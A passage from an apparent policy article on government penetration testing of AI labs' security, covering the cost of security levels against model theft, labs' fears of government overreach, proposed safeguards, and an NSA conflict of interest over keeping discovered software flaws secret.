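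Nobody knows the real numbers, and preserving the lead is only one reason for security. A stolen model could help a state or a criminal group do serious harm even if the lab stayed ahead. But the calculation shows why a government that cares mainly about the race might reasonably accept SL3 or SL4 and refuse to pay for SL5.

Labs may also worry about how else the government would use its new powers. An official who can halt a training run or fail an employee's background check could use the threat to influence what a lab builds or whom it hires. A lab that lets government attackers in might also reveal trade secrets, or flaws that bring more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on the limits of a test beforehand and begin with joint exercises in which the lab's own defenders watch every step. They also suggest letting a lab fix a problem before penalizing it.

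These safeguards do not remove the conflict of interest that Schell saw in the NSA. While testing a lab's defences, the agency might find a flaw in software that its foreign targets also use, and prefer to keep it secret. Keeping it secret would be harder if several agencies did the testing, or if testers had to tell the lab about every flaw they used to get in.
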